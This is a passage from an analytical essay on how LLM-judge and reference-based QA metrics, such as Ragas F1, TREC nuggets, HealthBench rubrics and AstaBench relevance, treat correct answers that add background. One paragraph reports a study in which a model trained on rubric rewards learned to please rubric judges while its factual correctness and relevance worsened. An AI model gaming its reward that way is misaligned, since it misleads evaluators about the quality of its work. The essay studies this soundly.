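F1 also doesn't distinguish true additions from false ones. Replacing B's claim about citrus trees with the false claim that scurvy is contagious would leave B's score at 0.40. In Ragas' own example, the reference says Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and an answer with the right year but the wrong country gets an F1 of 0.5. An answer with the right year and country plus four true facts about Einstein's work would also get 0.5.

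Ragas' answer correctness score averages F1 with semantic similarity, using adjustable weights. Including similarity could soften the penalty. With equal weights and an invented similarity of 0.8, for example, B would score 0.60 against the short reference instead of 0.40. But developers can also set a pass threshold, and B would still fail if it were 0.7.

Comparison with a short reference answer does not strictly measure relevance, but it too lowers the score of a correct answer that says more than required. Calling the score "correctness" arguably makes the problem worse. A developer might take a relevance score of 0.40 as a sign of rambling, but a correctness score of 0.40 suggests that most of the answer is wrong.

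The factual correctness metric has settings that change the penalty. F1 is the default, but developers can choose recall alone, which gives B a 1.0 with either reference, or precision alone, which gives it 0.25 with the short one. They can also control how finely the model splits sentences and how many details it keeps. Splitting B's three symptoms into separate claims would lower its F1 against the short reference to 0.33. Keeping only the main points would probably raise its F1 by leaving out some of the background, but it could also leave out false details.

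### A case from practice

A developer's short post, *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, describes this problem in a working product. The team's correctness metric, modelled on the one in Ragas, gave its system 55%, yet users preferred the system more than 70% of the time. The team found that the metric was counting additional facts as false positives. It switched to a metric that classifies each answer as a subset or superset of the expert-approved answer, equivalent to it, or in disagreement with it, and measured accuracy rose to 78%.

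The diagnosis is credible, since the formula predicts this error, but the numbers are hard to interpret. They come from one deployment, and the post doesn't give the sample size or specify what users compared the system with. A preference rate and a correctness score also measure different things, so they need not match.

The rise from 55% to 78% may overstate the effect of extra facts. F1 also penalises omissions, and the new metric presumably accepts answers that give only part of the reference, so some of the 23 points could come from those answers. The two percentages may also be on different scales. If the first was an average of partial scores and the second was the share of answers that passed, a passing answer with an F1 of 0.67 would have counted as 0.67 in the first and 1 in the second. The team also chose the new metric partly because it fitted user preferences better, so its closeness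 to them isn't independent confirmation.

### Matching words instead of claims

Older question-answering metrics compare words, which makes them even harsher on extra text. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference (for example, "vitamin C deficiency"), usually ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. Token F1 applies the F1 formula to individual words, and token recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

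| Answer | Exact match | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C deficiency | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scurvy comes from vitamin C deficiency | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The same sentence, plus 14 words on treatment | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

A correct answer written as a full sentence fails exact match and loses a third of its token F1, even if it adds no background.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, which scored 171,228 answers from four small open models. They gave the models up to five documents and asked questions about fictional events, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Half of the reference answers were no more than two tokens long. As the number of documents grew, exact match and token F1 gradually fell while token recall held steady. Exact match fell most for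 the models whose answers lengthened most, and Ross and colleagues conclude that the answers had become longer, not less correct.

The LLM judge used for the main results disagreed with exact match on 32.0% of answers. In every disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that exact match had rejected. Some of those answers may have stated the same fact in different words without adding anything.

The experiment provides less evidence about background than about length. Ross and colleagues told the models to give the shortest correct answer and cut them off at 64 tokens, which left little room for anything like Answer B. They also don't describe the extra words. Token recall can't detect a false addition, so it supports their conclusion only for the fact that the question asked about.

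LLM judges also agree with humans more closely than word matching does. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), all three LLM judges correlated better with human judgments of answers from eight models than exact match or token F1 did. In some comparisons, no answer from Llama 3.1 70B was identical to the reference, so the correlation with exact match could not be calculated.

### Whether LLM judges penalise length too

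Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers from seven models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The researchers divided the answers into five equal groups by length and compared the scores. Longer answers scored lower on two metrics that compare an answer with a reference: ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares their embeddings. Neither metric is an LLM judge, so this doesn't show that LLM judges mark down long answers when they have a reference.

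The LLM judges showed no such fall. The paper is inconsistent about what they did instead. Its introduction reports no significant length bias in LLM-based methods, but its detailed results and conclusion report a tendency to favour longer answers. On two of the three datasets, Claude 3.5's scores rose with length, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave similar average scores at all lengths but fewer very low scores to long answers. On the third, the LLM judges' scores rose more sharply with length than people's did.

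Both descriptions count against a general claim that LLM judges penalise longer answers. However, the study didn't vary length while holding quality constant, so the longer answers may have been better. The published judge instructions also include an informativeness scale that runs up to "highly informative", so a judge that gave fuller answers higher marks may have been following those instructions.

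*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) provides some indirect evidence, although its subject is warmth training. A GPT-4o judge marked answers to trivia, medical and other factual questions as correct or incorrect. Error rates were 0.32 percentage points lower for each additional 100 characters in the answer. This is only a small correlation, but a judge that treated every addition as an error would probably have produced the opposite result.

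A reference is also more useful for closed factual questions than for open-ended ones. In the study by Xian and colleagues, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on WikiEval, a set of factual questions with closed answers, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o with detailed instructions. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlations were −0.08 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for GPT-4o. A reference for an open-ended question is only one of many good answers, so a mismatch with it is weak evidence that a claim is wrong.

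F1 makes the most sense when the reference is supposed to be exhaustive. *ListQA* (2026) uses questions whose answers are lists, where an item that doesn't belong is usually an error. An LLM judge and human graders labelled 3,313 list items from three models as correct or incorrect, and agreed on 92.8% of them. The F1 scores calculated from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.965. But the human graders used the same criteria as the judge, so the test shows that the judge can apply the labels, not that F1 is the right way to combine them. The short reference for the scurvy question, unlike a list reference, wasn't meant to include every true thing a good answer could say.

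### Subsets and supersets

The most direct fix is to tell the judge that additions are acceptable. Under the judge prompt in the study by Ross and colleagues, an answer passes if it is more specific than the reference or includes the reference answer "along with additional information", and fails if it omits or contradicts the reference. Both A and B would pass with the short reference, regardless of how much background they included.

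Another option is to have the judge classify the relationship between the two texts, as the team with the 55% score did. The categories come from a template called "fact" in OpenAI's evals, an open-source collection of tests, and other tools have adapted it. Promptfoo's *Factuality* check, which is based on OpenAI's evals, gives the judge five options:

- The answer is a subset of the reference and consistent with it.
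- The answer is a superset of the reference and consistent with it.
- The answer contains all the same details as the reference.
- The answer and the reference disagree.
- They differ, but the differences don't matter for factuality.

By default, Promptfoo passes every category except disagreement, so a superset gets full credit. But developers can change the scores, and other versions of the check give a superset much less credit.

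Braintrust, a company that makes evaluation software, also adapted many of its tests from OpenAI's evals. The npm page for *vitest evals*, a testing package, reproduces Braintrust's factuality prompt. *Challenge 6.3*, a lesson in a free online course, scores an answer 0.4 if it contains only part of the reference answer and 0.6 if it contains all of it and more. Its prompt is nearly identical to Braintrust's, so these are probably Braintrust's own weights. If so, Braintrust's version gives only partial credit to a correct answer that says more than the reference.

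OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024) goes further and scores a superset 0, the same as a contradiction, and a subset 0.5. The table applies the three sets of scores to the scurvy answers.

| Scores | A, short reference | A, fuller reference | B, either reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's defaults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Challenge 6.3* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
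| OpenAI's hallucination test | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

OpenAI's guide gave added material a zero because the extra details in its test were usually false. GPT-4o wrote fake answers to questions about reading passages without seeing the passages, and it was supposed to add made-up details if it knew an answer. On 270 fake answers, the judge with the five categories scored 98%, compared with 95% for a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10. A judge that gave every answer a 0 would have scored 100%, because the comparison included no correct answers. The comparison therefore can't show how many true additions the stricter scoring would reject, and a developer who copied those scores for ordinary use could fail every correct answer that adds information.

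The categories also have gaps. An answer that gives the cause of scurvy, its symptoms and its treatment but leaves out collagen is neither a subset nor a superset of the fuller reference. A judge might choose the last option, that the differences don't matter, which gets full credit in all three versions. It might also choose that option for Answer B, which would then score 1 instead of 0.6 or 0. Two judges could therefore agree about the facts and still give very different scores.

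### Checking the extra claims

A judge that accepts additions can miss a false one, because a false addition may not contradict the reference. The short reference doesn't cover whether scurvy is contagious, so an answer that gives the right cause and then claims that the disease is contagious is arguably a consistent superset. Promptfoo would give it full marks by default. Ross and colleagues used a prompt with the same weakness, and they instructed the judge not to rely on outside knowledge. That instruction was sensible for fictional events, but with real questions it would stop the judge from using outside facts about scurvy.

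The same prompt accepts an answer that includes the reference answer "among a short list of items". An answer that attributes scurvy to a lack of iron, vitamin C or vitamin D could pass, even though it only narrows the cause to three candidates.

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* has a safer rule for questions about eye conditions, which allows additions but rejects an answer that contains anything clinically incorrect. To apply such a rule, the judge has to check the extra claims against something other than the reference. The table shows what that check adds with the short reference.

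| Answer | Recall | Precision against the reference | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B with the contagion claim instead of the citrus claim | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The two versions of B get different results only in the last column. That column doesn't penalise the citrus claim, because the claim is true, so a developer who wants to discourage irrelevant facts still needs a separate relevance score. Nugget recall, the share of required facts that an answer contains, also ignores additions, so it needs the same kind of fact check.

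The judge needs to check only the claims that the reference doesn't support, six in B and none in A. For a RAG system, the obvious way to check them is against the retrieved documents, though a claim the documents don't mention could still be true. A judge that relies on its own memory uses less compute but may miss errors that it shares with the model it is grading.

It would be better to keep verified extra claims on a separate list of optional facts, so that the judge can accept them without penalizing answers that omit them. Adding them to the reference would give later answers credit for including them, but with F1 it would shift the penalty to short answers, as when A fell from 1.0 to 0.67 with the fuller reference.

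## Fact lists and question-specific criteria

F1 uses one reference answer to identify both what an answer left out and what it shouldn't have included. With a fact list, these are separate decisions. Whoever writes the list first decides which facts a good answer must contain, then how strictly to treat everything else.

### Nuggets and the length allowance

The approach comes from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US standards agency NIST. In the 2000s, its question-answering tracks included questions without a single short answer, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes how human assessors graded the answers. An assessor used the answers from every system and notes from earlier searches to write a list of nuggets. A nugget is one fact that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor marked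 nuggets as "vital" if a good answer had to include them. The others, labelled "okay", were welcome but optional.

Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that an answer contains. Slides by Dang, also of NIST, confirm that okay nuggets add nothing to it. Precision was harder to measure, because Voorhees saw no effective way to count every idea in an answer, so TREC used length instead. Each nugget that an answer matched, vital or okay, earned it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

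Precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The final score treats recall as three times as important as precision:

F(β = 3) = (10 × precision × recall) / (9 × precision + recall)

Under this formula, a true fact that isn't on the list counts against an answer only for the characters it takes up, the same as padding of equal length. When the claims in the scurvy example are written as plain sentences, Answer A has 37 characters and Answer B has 272, not counting spaces. The table uses the short and fuller references as nugget lists.

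| Nugget list | A, vital recall | B, vital recall | A, F(β = 3) | B, F(β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, both facts vital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fuller, all four facts vital | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Fuller, collagen and treatment okay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the short list, B exceeds its 200-character allowance but loses only 0.03. B scored 0.40 against the same reference when every unlisted claim counted as a false positive. The last row is probably the fairest result for this question, because B can add background and A doesn't need to.

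This allowance leads to much larger penalties for answers of the length that models often write today. A 400-word answer has roughly 2,000 characters without spaces. If it covered both facts on the short list and matched nothing else, it would score 0.53. A developer reusing the formula would need a larger allowance or a long list of okay nuggets.

People also disagree about what belongs on a list. For the 2005 track, someone at the University of Maryland listed what seemed to be good nuggets for each question. TREC graded them like any other entry, and they averaged 0.299, while the best system got 0.248. Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, suggest that the low score may reflect how much people differ over what is interesting. But some of the entry repeated information from earlier questions, which the rules excluded, so disagreement may not fully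 explain the score.

### Automated lists and the reward for including everything

TREC's RAG track, which began in 2024, gave much of this work to language models. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. It then checks whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. A second score gives okay nuggets the same weight as vital ones, whereas the LiveRAG coverage formula gives its useful claims only 30% of the weight.

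Neither score includes precision, so true background can't lower them, and unfortunately false or irrelevant additions can't either. With the short list, an answer would get a perfect score if it gave the cause of scurvy, wrongly warned that the disease is contagious and then described citrus farming for 300 words. With the fuller list, a system that isn't shown which background facts are vital does best by including every fact it can fit.

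A terse answer's score depends heavily on how each fact is labelled. If the collagen and treatment facts are labelled vital, A loses half its score for leaving them out, but if they are labelled okay, it loses nothing. GPT-4o labelled 66% to 73% of its nuggets vital, depending on the set of topics, while NIST assessors labelled about 60% of theirs vital. Terse answers may therefore score a little lower against a fully automatic list.

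The track was stricter about retrieved passages than about answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reprints a grading prompt that lowers a passage's grade by one level for some irrelevant information and by two for a lot. The main score for answers in 2025 was still vital recall.

Longer answers seem to do better when scored by recall. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, compared length with coverage within each topic and found an average rank correlation of 0.42 using human-written rubrics and 0.72 using automatic nuggets. Stronger systems may write longer reports, so this doesn't prove that length raised the scores.

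Human graders also compared two of the team's systems side by side. On 13 of the 17 topics in the first batch, they favoured the system that covered fewer rubric items (82% on average, against 89%). On a question about school safety, the favoured system covered a third of the items and the other covered five-sixths. The favoured reports were usually shorter, but the difference in length did not predict how strongly people preferred them. In a second batch, where graders first wrote their own nuggets, the preference reversed, though not significantly. People care about more than coverage, but these results don't show that they dislike extra facts.

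The problem could be worse when developers train models on such scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to satisfy medical and science rubrics. Judges given the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. Completeness improved, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. Criteria that reward including certain content were associated with longer answers that made more claims.

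Automated nuggets are also more reliable for ranking systems than for grading single answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores from lists that NIST assessors had edited and applied themselves, and the two system rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical order). The correlation was 0.73 when assessors wrote the lists from scratch. On individual topics, the average correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they consider the method inadequate for diagnosing single answers. Keeping the human-edited list and automating only the matching raised one of these averages from 0.49 to 0.66, so the list itself accounts for much of the disagreement.

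### A cap on the number of facts

One way to limit the reward for extra facts is to stop counting them at some point. Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed F1 at K, where K is the number of facts a reader wants. If an answer has S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

Precision = S / (S + N)

Recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. There is no list of expected facts, so any true and relevant fact counts towards K. If the reader wants two facts, A and B both score 1.0. If the reader wants five, A scores 0.57 and B still scores 1.0. Replacing B's citrus claim with the false claim about contagion would lower its score to 0.93.

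This treats background well, since a true fact beyond K neither helps nor hurts an accurate answer. But the metric doesn't check which facts the answer contains. An answer that includes all five of B's useful claims but omits the cause would score 1.0 when K is 5, without answering the question. K is also hard to choose. A value that suits a request for an essay would give A a very low score, and two people who ask the same question about scurvy may want different amounts of detail.

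### Criteria that name the unwanted content

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer gets the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones. The score is the total divided by the maximum positive points, so a true fact that matches no criterion doesn't affect it.

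Suppose a rubric for the scurvy question gives 10 points for the cause and 4 for the treatment, and deducts 3 for discussing the origin of citrus fruit and 8 for claiming that scurvy is contagious. Mahmoud and colleagues give a different formula that awards points for avoiding unwanted content and includes the negative criteria in the denominator. The table shows both formulas.

| Answer | HealthBench formula | Formula in Mahmoud and colleagues |
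|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| B without citrus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full B | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| B with the contagion claim instead of the citrus claim | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Under both formulas, B loses points for the citrus claim but not for the useful claims. A loses fewer points under the second formula because it contains nothing the rubric forbids.

Negative criteria only penalize unwanted content that someone anticipated. Few physicians would think to write a criterion about citrus trees, and without one, full B would score 1.0. Negative criteria therefore work better for predictable faults, such as a common medical myth, than for stray facts.

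Physicians wrote many negative criteria, which describe content to avoid. They made up 12,218 of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews. But some negative criteria penalise an answer for saying too little. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of a rubric for a user whose neck hurts from looking at a phone. The rubric deducts 5 points for not advising the user to seek professional help if symptoms such as tingling get worse. It also awards 6 points for suggesting more calls and less texting, which a strict relevance judge could easily have called a tangent.

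ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports, also uses negative criteria, so the approach isn't limited to medicine.

Judges seem fairly good at deciding whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was between 79 and 81 out of 100, about as high as agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. These scores don't measure whether the criteria themselves are the right ones.

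### Checklists scored by F1

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to score long professional documents, such as summaries of legal cases. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each type of task. For each item, a language model extracts the relevant content from the answer and from an expert's reference, and GPT-4o compares the two. Recall is the share of items for which the answer contains everything in the reference. Precision is the share for which the reference contains everything in the answer.

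Material that fits no checklist item doesn't affect the score. But an answer that adds a true detail under an item can lose precision credit for the whole item. Suppose the scurvy checklist has three items (cause, role of vitamin C and treatment) and the judge uses the fuller reference. What B says about symptoms, timing and citrus trees fits none of them. Under the role of vitamin C, though, B adds that the body cannot make the vitamin, which the reference doesn't mention. B's precision is therefore 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. Removing that useful fact would raise B's F1 to 1.0, while removing the citrus claim would not change it. A has a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is at most 0.50.

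Ruan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely as judges on four tasks, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. The result therefore depends little on which of the two models judges, but both could make the same mistake about extra detail, and the paper doesn't report how often experts agree with the judge's comparisons. People and models also checked GPT-4o's extraction of reference content on two tasks and found it more than 90% faithful and complete.

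### Adjustments for length in 2026

The simplest limit on length is a word cap. TREC's RAG track allowed 400 words in 2024 and 2025, and 1,024 in 2026. Answer B has 56 words, so none of these caps would affect it. A cap makes a system choose between facts only when its answer is close to the limit, so it doesn't discourage off-topic material in shorter answers.

Some medical benchmarks now adjust scores for length. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of real chats with clinicians, lowers the scores of long answers. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it does this before averaging the grades, so each long answer loses points even if the model's other answers are short.

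In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the KMed Team at NAVER (2026) used a length adjustment with a pivot of 2,000 characters, which lowered their model's score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult version of the original benchmark, from 41.87 to 25.25. The unadjusted score was the highest among the models they compared. The adjustment depends on length alone, so the drop doesn't show how much of the extra text was padding. Answer B, at about 330 characters with spaces, should lose no points.

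*MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system made up of several AI agents, gives an example of how developers respond to such a penalty. Across 525 samples, answers under 2,000 characters had the worst average score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000, the penalty outweighed the gain from meeting more criteria. The developers then told the system to cut filler but keep drug doses, warning signs and other clinical details, which reduced the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The penalty probably encouraged this sensible change. But it could also lead a system to drop useful facts that the rubric doesn't mention, since leaving them out wouldn't lower the score.

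*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the effect of length directly, using concise, default and detailed responses from two models to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters, and the researchers used this slope to adjust the scores of all ten models they tested. At that rate, B would lose less than 0.02 relative to A. The researchers treat the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity check, because the slope came from just two of the ten models. They also note that the slope reflects changes in the content of the responses as well as their length. Subtracting all of it could therefore remove some credit that longer answers earned for useful facts.

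### Who writes the list

A list drawn from one answer has the same omissions as that answer. If a doctor answers the scurvy question in one sentence, the list has two facts, and no scoring rule that relies on the list gives B credit for its background. Short replies from doctors are common. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers had 200 to 500. The benchmark collected answers from four to six experts for each question, so a list could at least combine what several of them thought worth mentioning.

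Human graders can also inherit a reference's omissions. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well automatic metrics choose between two long answers. Its annotators took the key facts from a single reference, which two experts had checked, and picked the answer that matched more of them. They treated other information as useless or verbose. With the short reference, such annotators should call A and B a tie, even if they found B more helpful. A metric that agreed with them perfectly would ignore useful background in the same way, so high agreement with these labels is weak evidence that a metric treats such background fairly.

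A different bias can arise when a language model writes the list. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier benchmark of research reports in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answer. The same model then scored over 97% of the maximum on all four measures, far ahead of other models. A model that writes the list will tend to include the background it would mention itself.

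For their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues had 38 professionals write 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, without help from language models. Reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even experts rarely write a good list on the first attempt. But the finished criteria were clear enough that when other experts repeated some of the grading, agreement corrected for chance was 0.91.

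The judge in *ProfBench* sees the answer and a criterion but not the question, so it cannot reject a fact as irrelevant to the question. Experts have already chosen which facts earn credit, and they sometimes include background. For a memo on how an organisation raised money for vaccines, one criterion rewards stating that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A judge that compared this statement only with the questions about finance might well call it a digression.

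Combining several sources reduces omissions but can make a list too demanding. In the 2004 track, the assessor saw every system's answers before writing the nuggets, so a useful fact could be listed even if only one system mentioned it. That helps answers like B, and it also helps A as long as the assessor labels the additions "okay". If the assessor labels them "vital", a terse answer loses points for each one it omits.

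## What experts count as irrelevant

A low relevance score is a mistake only if experts would score the answer higher. Formulas and rubrics show where a judge could mark down Answer B, but not whether an expert would do the same. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a March 2026 study by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. They compared an LLM judge's relevance scores with experts' opinions on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long, cited reports on computer science.

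### How the benchmark scores relevance

Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, describe how the benchmark works. Its 100 test questions came from users of a tool that answers scientific questions. One example is how researchers typically evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each report four scores, and the final score is their average:

- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that the judge does not flag as irrelevant.
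- Answer coverage is a weighted share of the points on a rubric for that question.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support their claims.

The relevance prompt sets an unusually low bar for background. It treats "useful background in general" as relevant, along with any paragraph that puts another part of the answer in context. For a question about the conditions of horses in South Africa, a paragraph on animal welfare there is potentially relevant, but one on pigs is not. The collagen claim in Answer B should pass by this standard because it explains the bleeding gums.

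But the prompt also describes irrelevant paragraphs as ones that "don't directly answer the query", and it ends with an instruction to catch all of them. A judge that gave those lines more weight could still flag useful background.

An answer can earn coverage points for the same background. One sample rubric is for the question of how AI hallucination is linked to AI bias. Five critical points are worth 1/7 of the coverage score each, and four "valuable" points are worth 1/14 each. One of the valuable points is how to reduce both problems, which the user didn't ask about.

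A paragraph on that point could therefore raise coverage and lower relevance. If a report has n relevant paragraphs and gains one that the judge flags as irrelevant, its relevance falls by 1/(n + 1). Fully covering a valuable point raises coverage by 1/14. The two scores have equal weight, so the effects cancel when n is 13. Ignoring any effect on the citation scores, adding the paragraph lowers the overall score of a shorter report and raises that of a longer one.

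### Three rounds of expert grading

In the study, five expert annotators ranked reports from different systems three at a time. Each ranking gave three pairs to compare with the judge's scores.

| Round | Graders | Questions | Pairs | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Experts given questions at random, two for each comparison | 200 | 600 | Overall preference |
| Near-experts | Four computer scientists, on existing questions in or near their field | 20 | 60 | Relevance, coverage and citations, then overall preference |
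| Deep experts | All five, on questions they wrote about topics they knew intimately | 25 | 75 | The same |

The second and third rounds matter most here because an overall preference can depend on many things besides relevance. The table shows how often the judge, when scoring relevance, picked the same report as the experts or called a tie when they did.

| Experts' judgment | Agreement with the relevance score | Kendall correlation |
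|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, random assignment | 34.5% | – |
| The same, where the experts agreed with each other | 35.2% | – |
| Overall preference, near-experts | 31.7% | 0.00 |
| Overall preference, deep experts | 22.7% | −0.02 |
| Relevance marks, near-experts | 43.3% | 0.26 |
| Relevance marks, deep experts | 54.7% | 0.23 |

The relevance score barely predicted which report an expert would prefer, and it was only modestly related to the experts' own relevance marks. The benchmark's final score predicted preferences better, matching 51.6% of them in the first round and 62.4% where the experts agreed with each other.

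Experts seem to care about relevance. One annotator's overall preferences most closely followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's followed those for relevance and citation recall. The annotators also rated each report's background, informativeness, organisation and flow, which influenced their preferences to different degrees.

### What ties do to the percentages

The judge agreed with the experts on 34.5% of pairs. Experts could call two reports equal, so each pair had three possible outcomes. The researchers counted the judge's scores as tied when they differed by less than a threshold, which they set to produce about as many ties as the experts had. If only one side called a tie, the pair counted as a disagreement, so the judge did not necessarily prefer the wrong report in all of the other 65.5% of pairs.

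Ties also change how much agreement to expect from guessing. Suppose the experts and the judge each call a tie in a share t of pairs, and otherwise choose either report equally often. If their verdicts are unrelated, they will agree in this share of pairs:

Chance agreement = t² + (1 − t)² / 2

Chance agreement is 41% when a tenth of pairs are ties, 33% when a third are, and 54% when 70% are. The deep experts' 54.7% could therefore be a good result or no better than chance, depending on the tie rate. The Kendall correlation is more reliable because it should be close to zero for unrelated verdicts, whatever the tie rate. By that measure, the judge's relevance scores matched the two groups' marks about equally well.

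Some of the agreement rates are below a third, the lowest value the formula can give. The most likely explanation is that the judge's scores had more ties than the experts' verdicts. Raising the threshold can create ties, but no threshold can break an exact tie, such as when the judge flags nothing in either report. If so, the relevance score often failed to distinguish between two reports, rather than favouring the worse one.

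The researchers' check with other judges fits this explanation. They scored the same reports with six judge configurations and compared the results with the experts' overall preferences.

| Judge | Agreement of relevance score with preference | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh run | 29.6% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.3% | 0.00 |
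| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 25.8% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, test questions only | 39.2% | −0.03 |

The GPT models have higher percentages, but their correlations are also about zero. Their percentages may be higher only because they flagged more paragraphs and so produced fewer exact ties. The official judge model dropped from 34.5% to 29.6% when the researchers reran it, so small differences between judges mean little. All six configurations use models from 2025. The check also used overall preferences, so it does not show whether another judge would match experts' relevance marks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

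### How well experts agree with each other

A second expert might not do much better than a correlation of about 0.25. In the first round, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs. The researchers report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit when only one expert calls a tie. That can't be quite right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead, in which case the experts chose opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

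Similar reports are also hard to rank. When the researchers compared only the systems that the experts ranked first and last overall, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs, and the benchmark's final score agreed with the experts on 83.7%.

These figures are for overall preference. In the rounds with separate relevance marks, only one expert graded each question, so there is no measure of how well experts agree on relevance. The nearest comparison is Shomee and colleagues' study of natural-hazard answers, where two people's relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.22. The material and scoring were different, but the judge could plausibly match an expert on relevance about as well as another expert would.

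### Near-experts and deep experts

The Allen Institute researchers conclude that relevance judgments are highly sensitive to expertise, partly because agreement was 43.3% with near-experts (26 of 60 pairs) and 54.7% with deep experts (41 of 75). This comparison is weak evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if every pair were independent.

For the second round, the deep experts also wrote new questions, a fifth annotator joined, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit, whose reports had consistently caused disagreement between experts and the judge. Any of these changes could have raised the agreement rate. However, the correlation fell slightly.

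A follow-up review gives better evidence about expertise. The researchers picked the ten questions from each round with the largest gaps between the experts' overall scores and the judge's. They showed the experts 151 passages on which the experts and the judge had disagreed about relevance. For each passage, the expert could keep the original verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

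Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This contrast between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

Even on questions chosen for large disagreements, experts who looked again still said the judge was wrong only about one time in six. Many low relevance scores may therefore be defensible, including some given for background that the expert had first accepted.

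However, the review may have favoured the judge. Experts saw its reasoning where any was available, and the relevance prompt requires a reason only when the judge flags a paragraph. Experts could therefore read an argument for rejecting a paragraph they had accepted, but not for accepting one they had rejected. It is also easy to write a plausible objection to almost any background, since by definition it doesn't directly answer the question. Near-experts, who know the topic less well, might be easier to persuade.

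### Too strict or too lenient

These agreement rates and correlations don't show whether the judge flags more or fewer paragraphs as irrelevant than experts do, which matters most for knowledge-rich answers. A judge that flagged every background paragraph and one that never flagged anything could both agree poorly with experts, but only the first would be unfair to Answer B.

In a separate test of citations, 15 researchers checked 80 claims from the reports and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the human rejected. But a judge that is lenient about evidence can still be strict about relevance, so this result is only weak evidence of how it treats background information.

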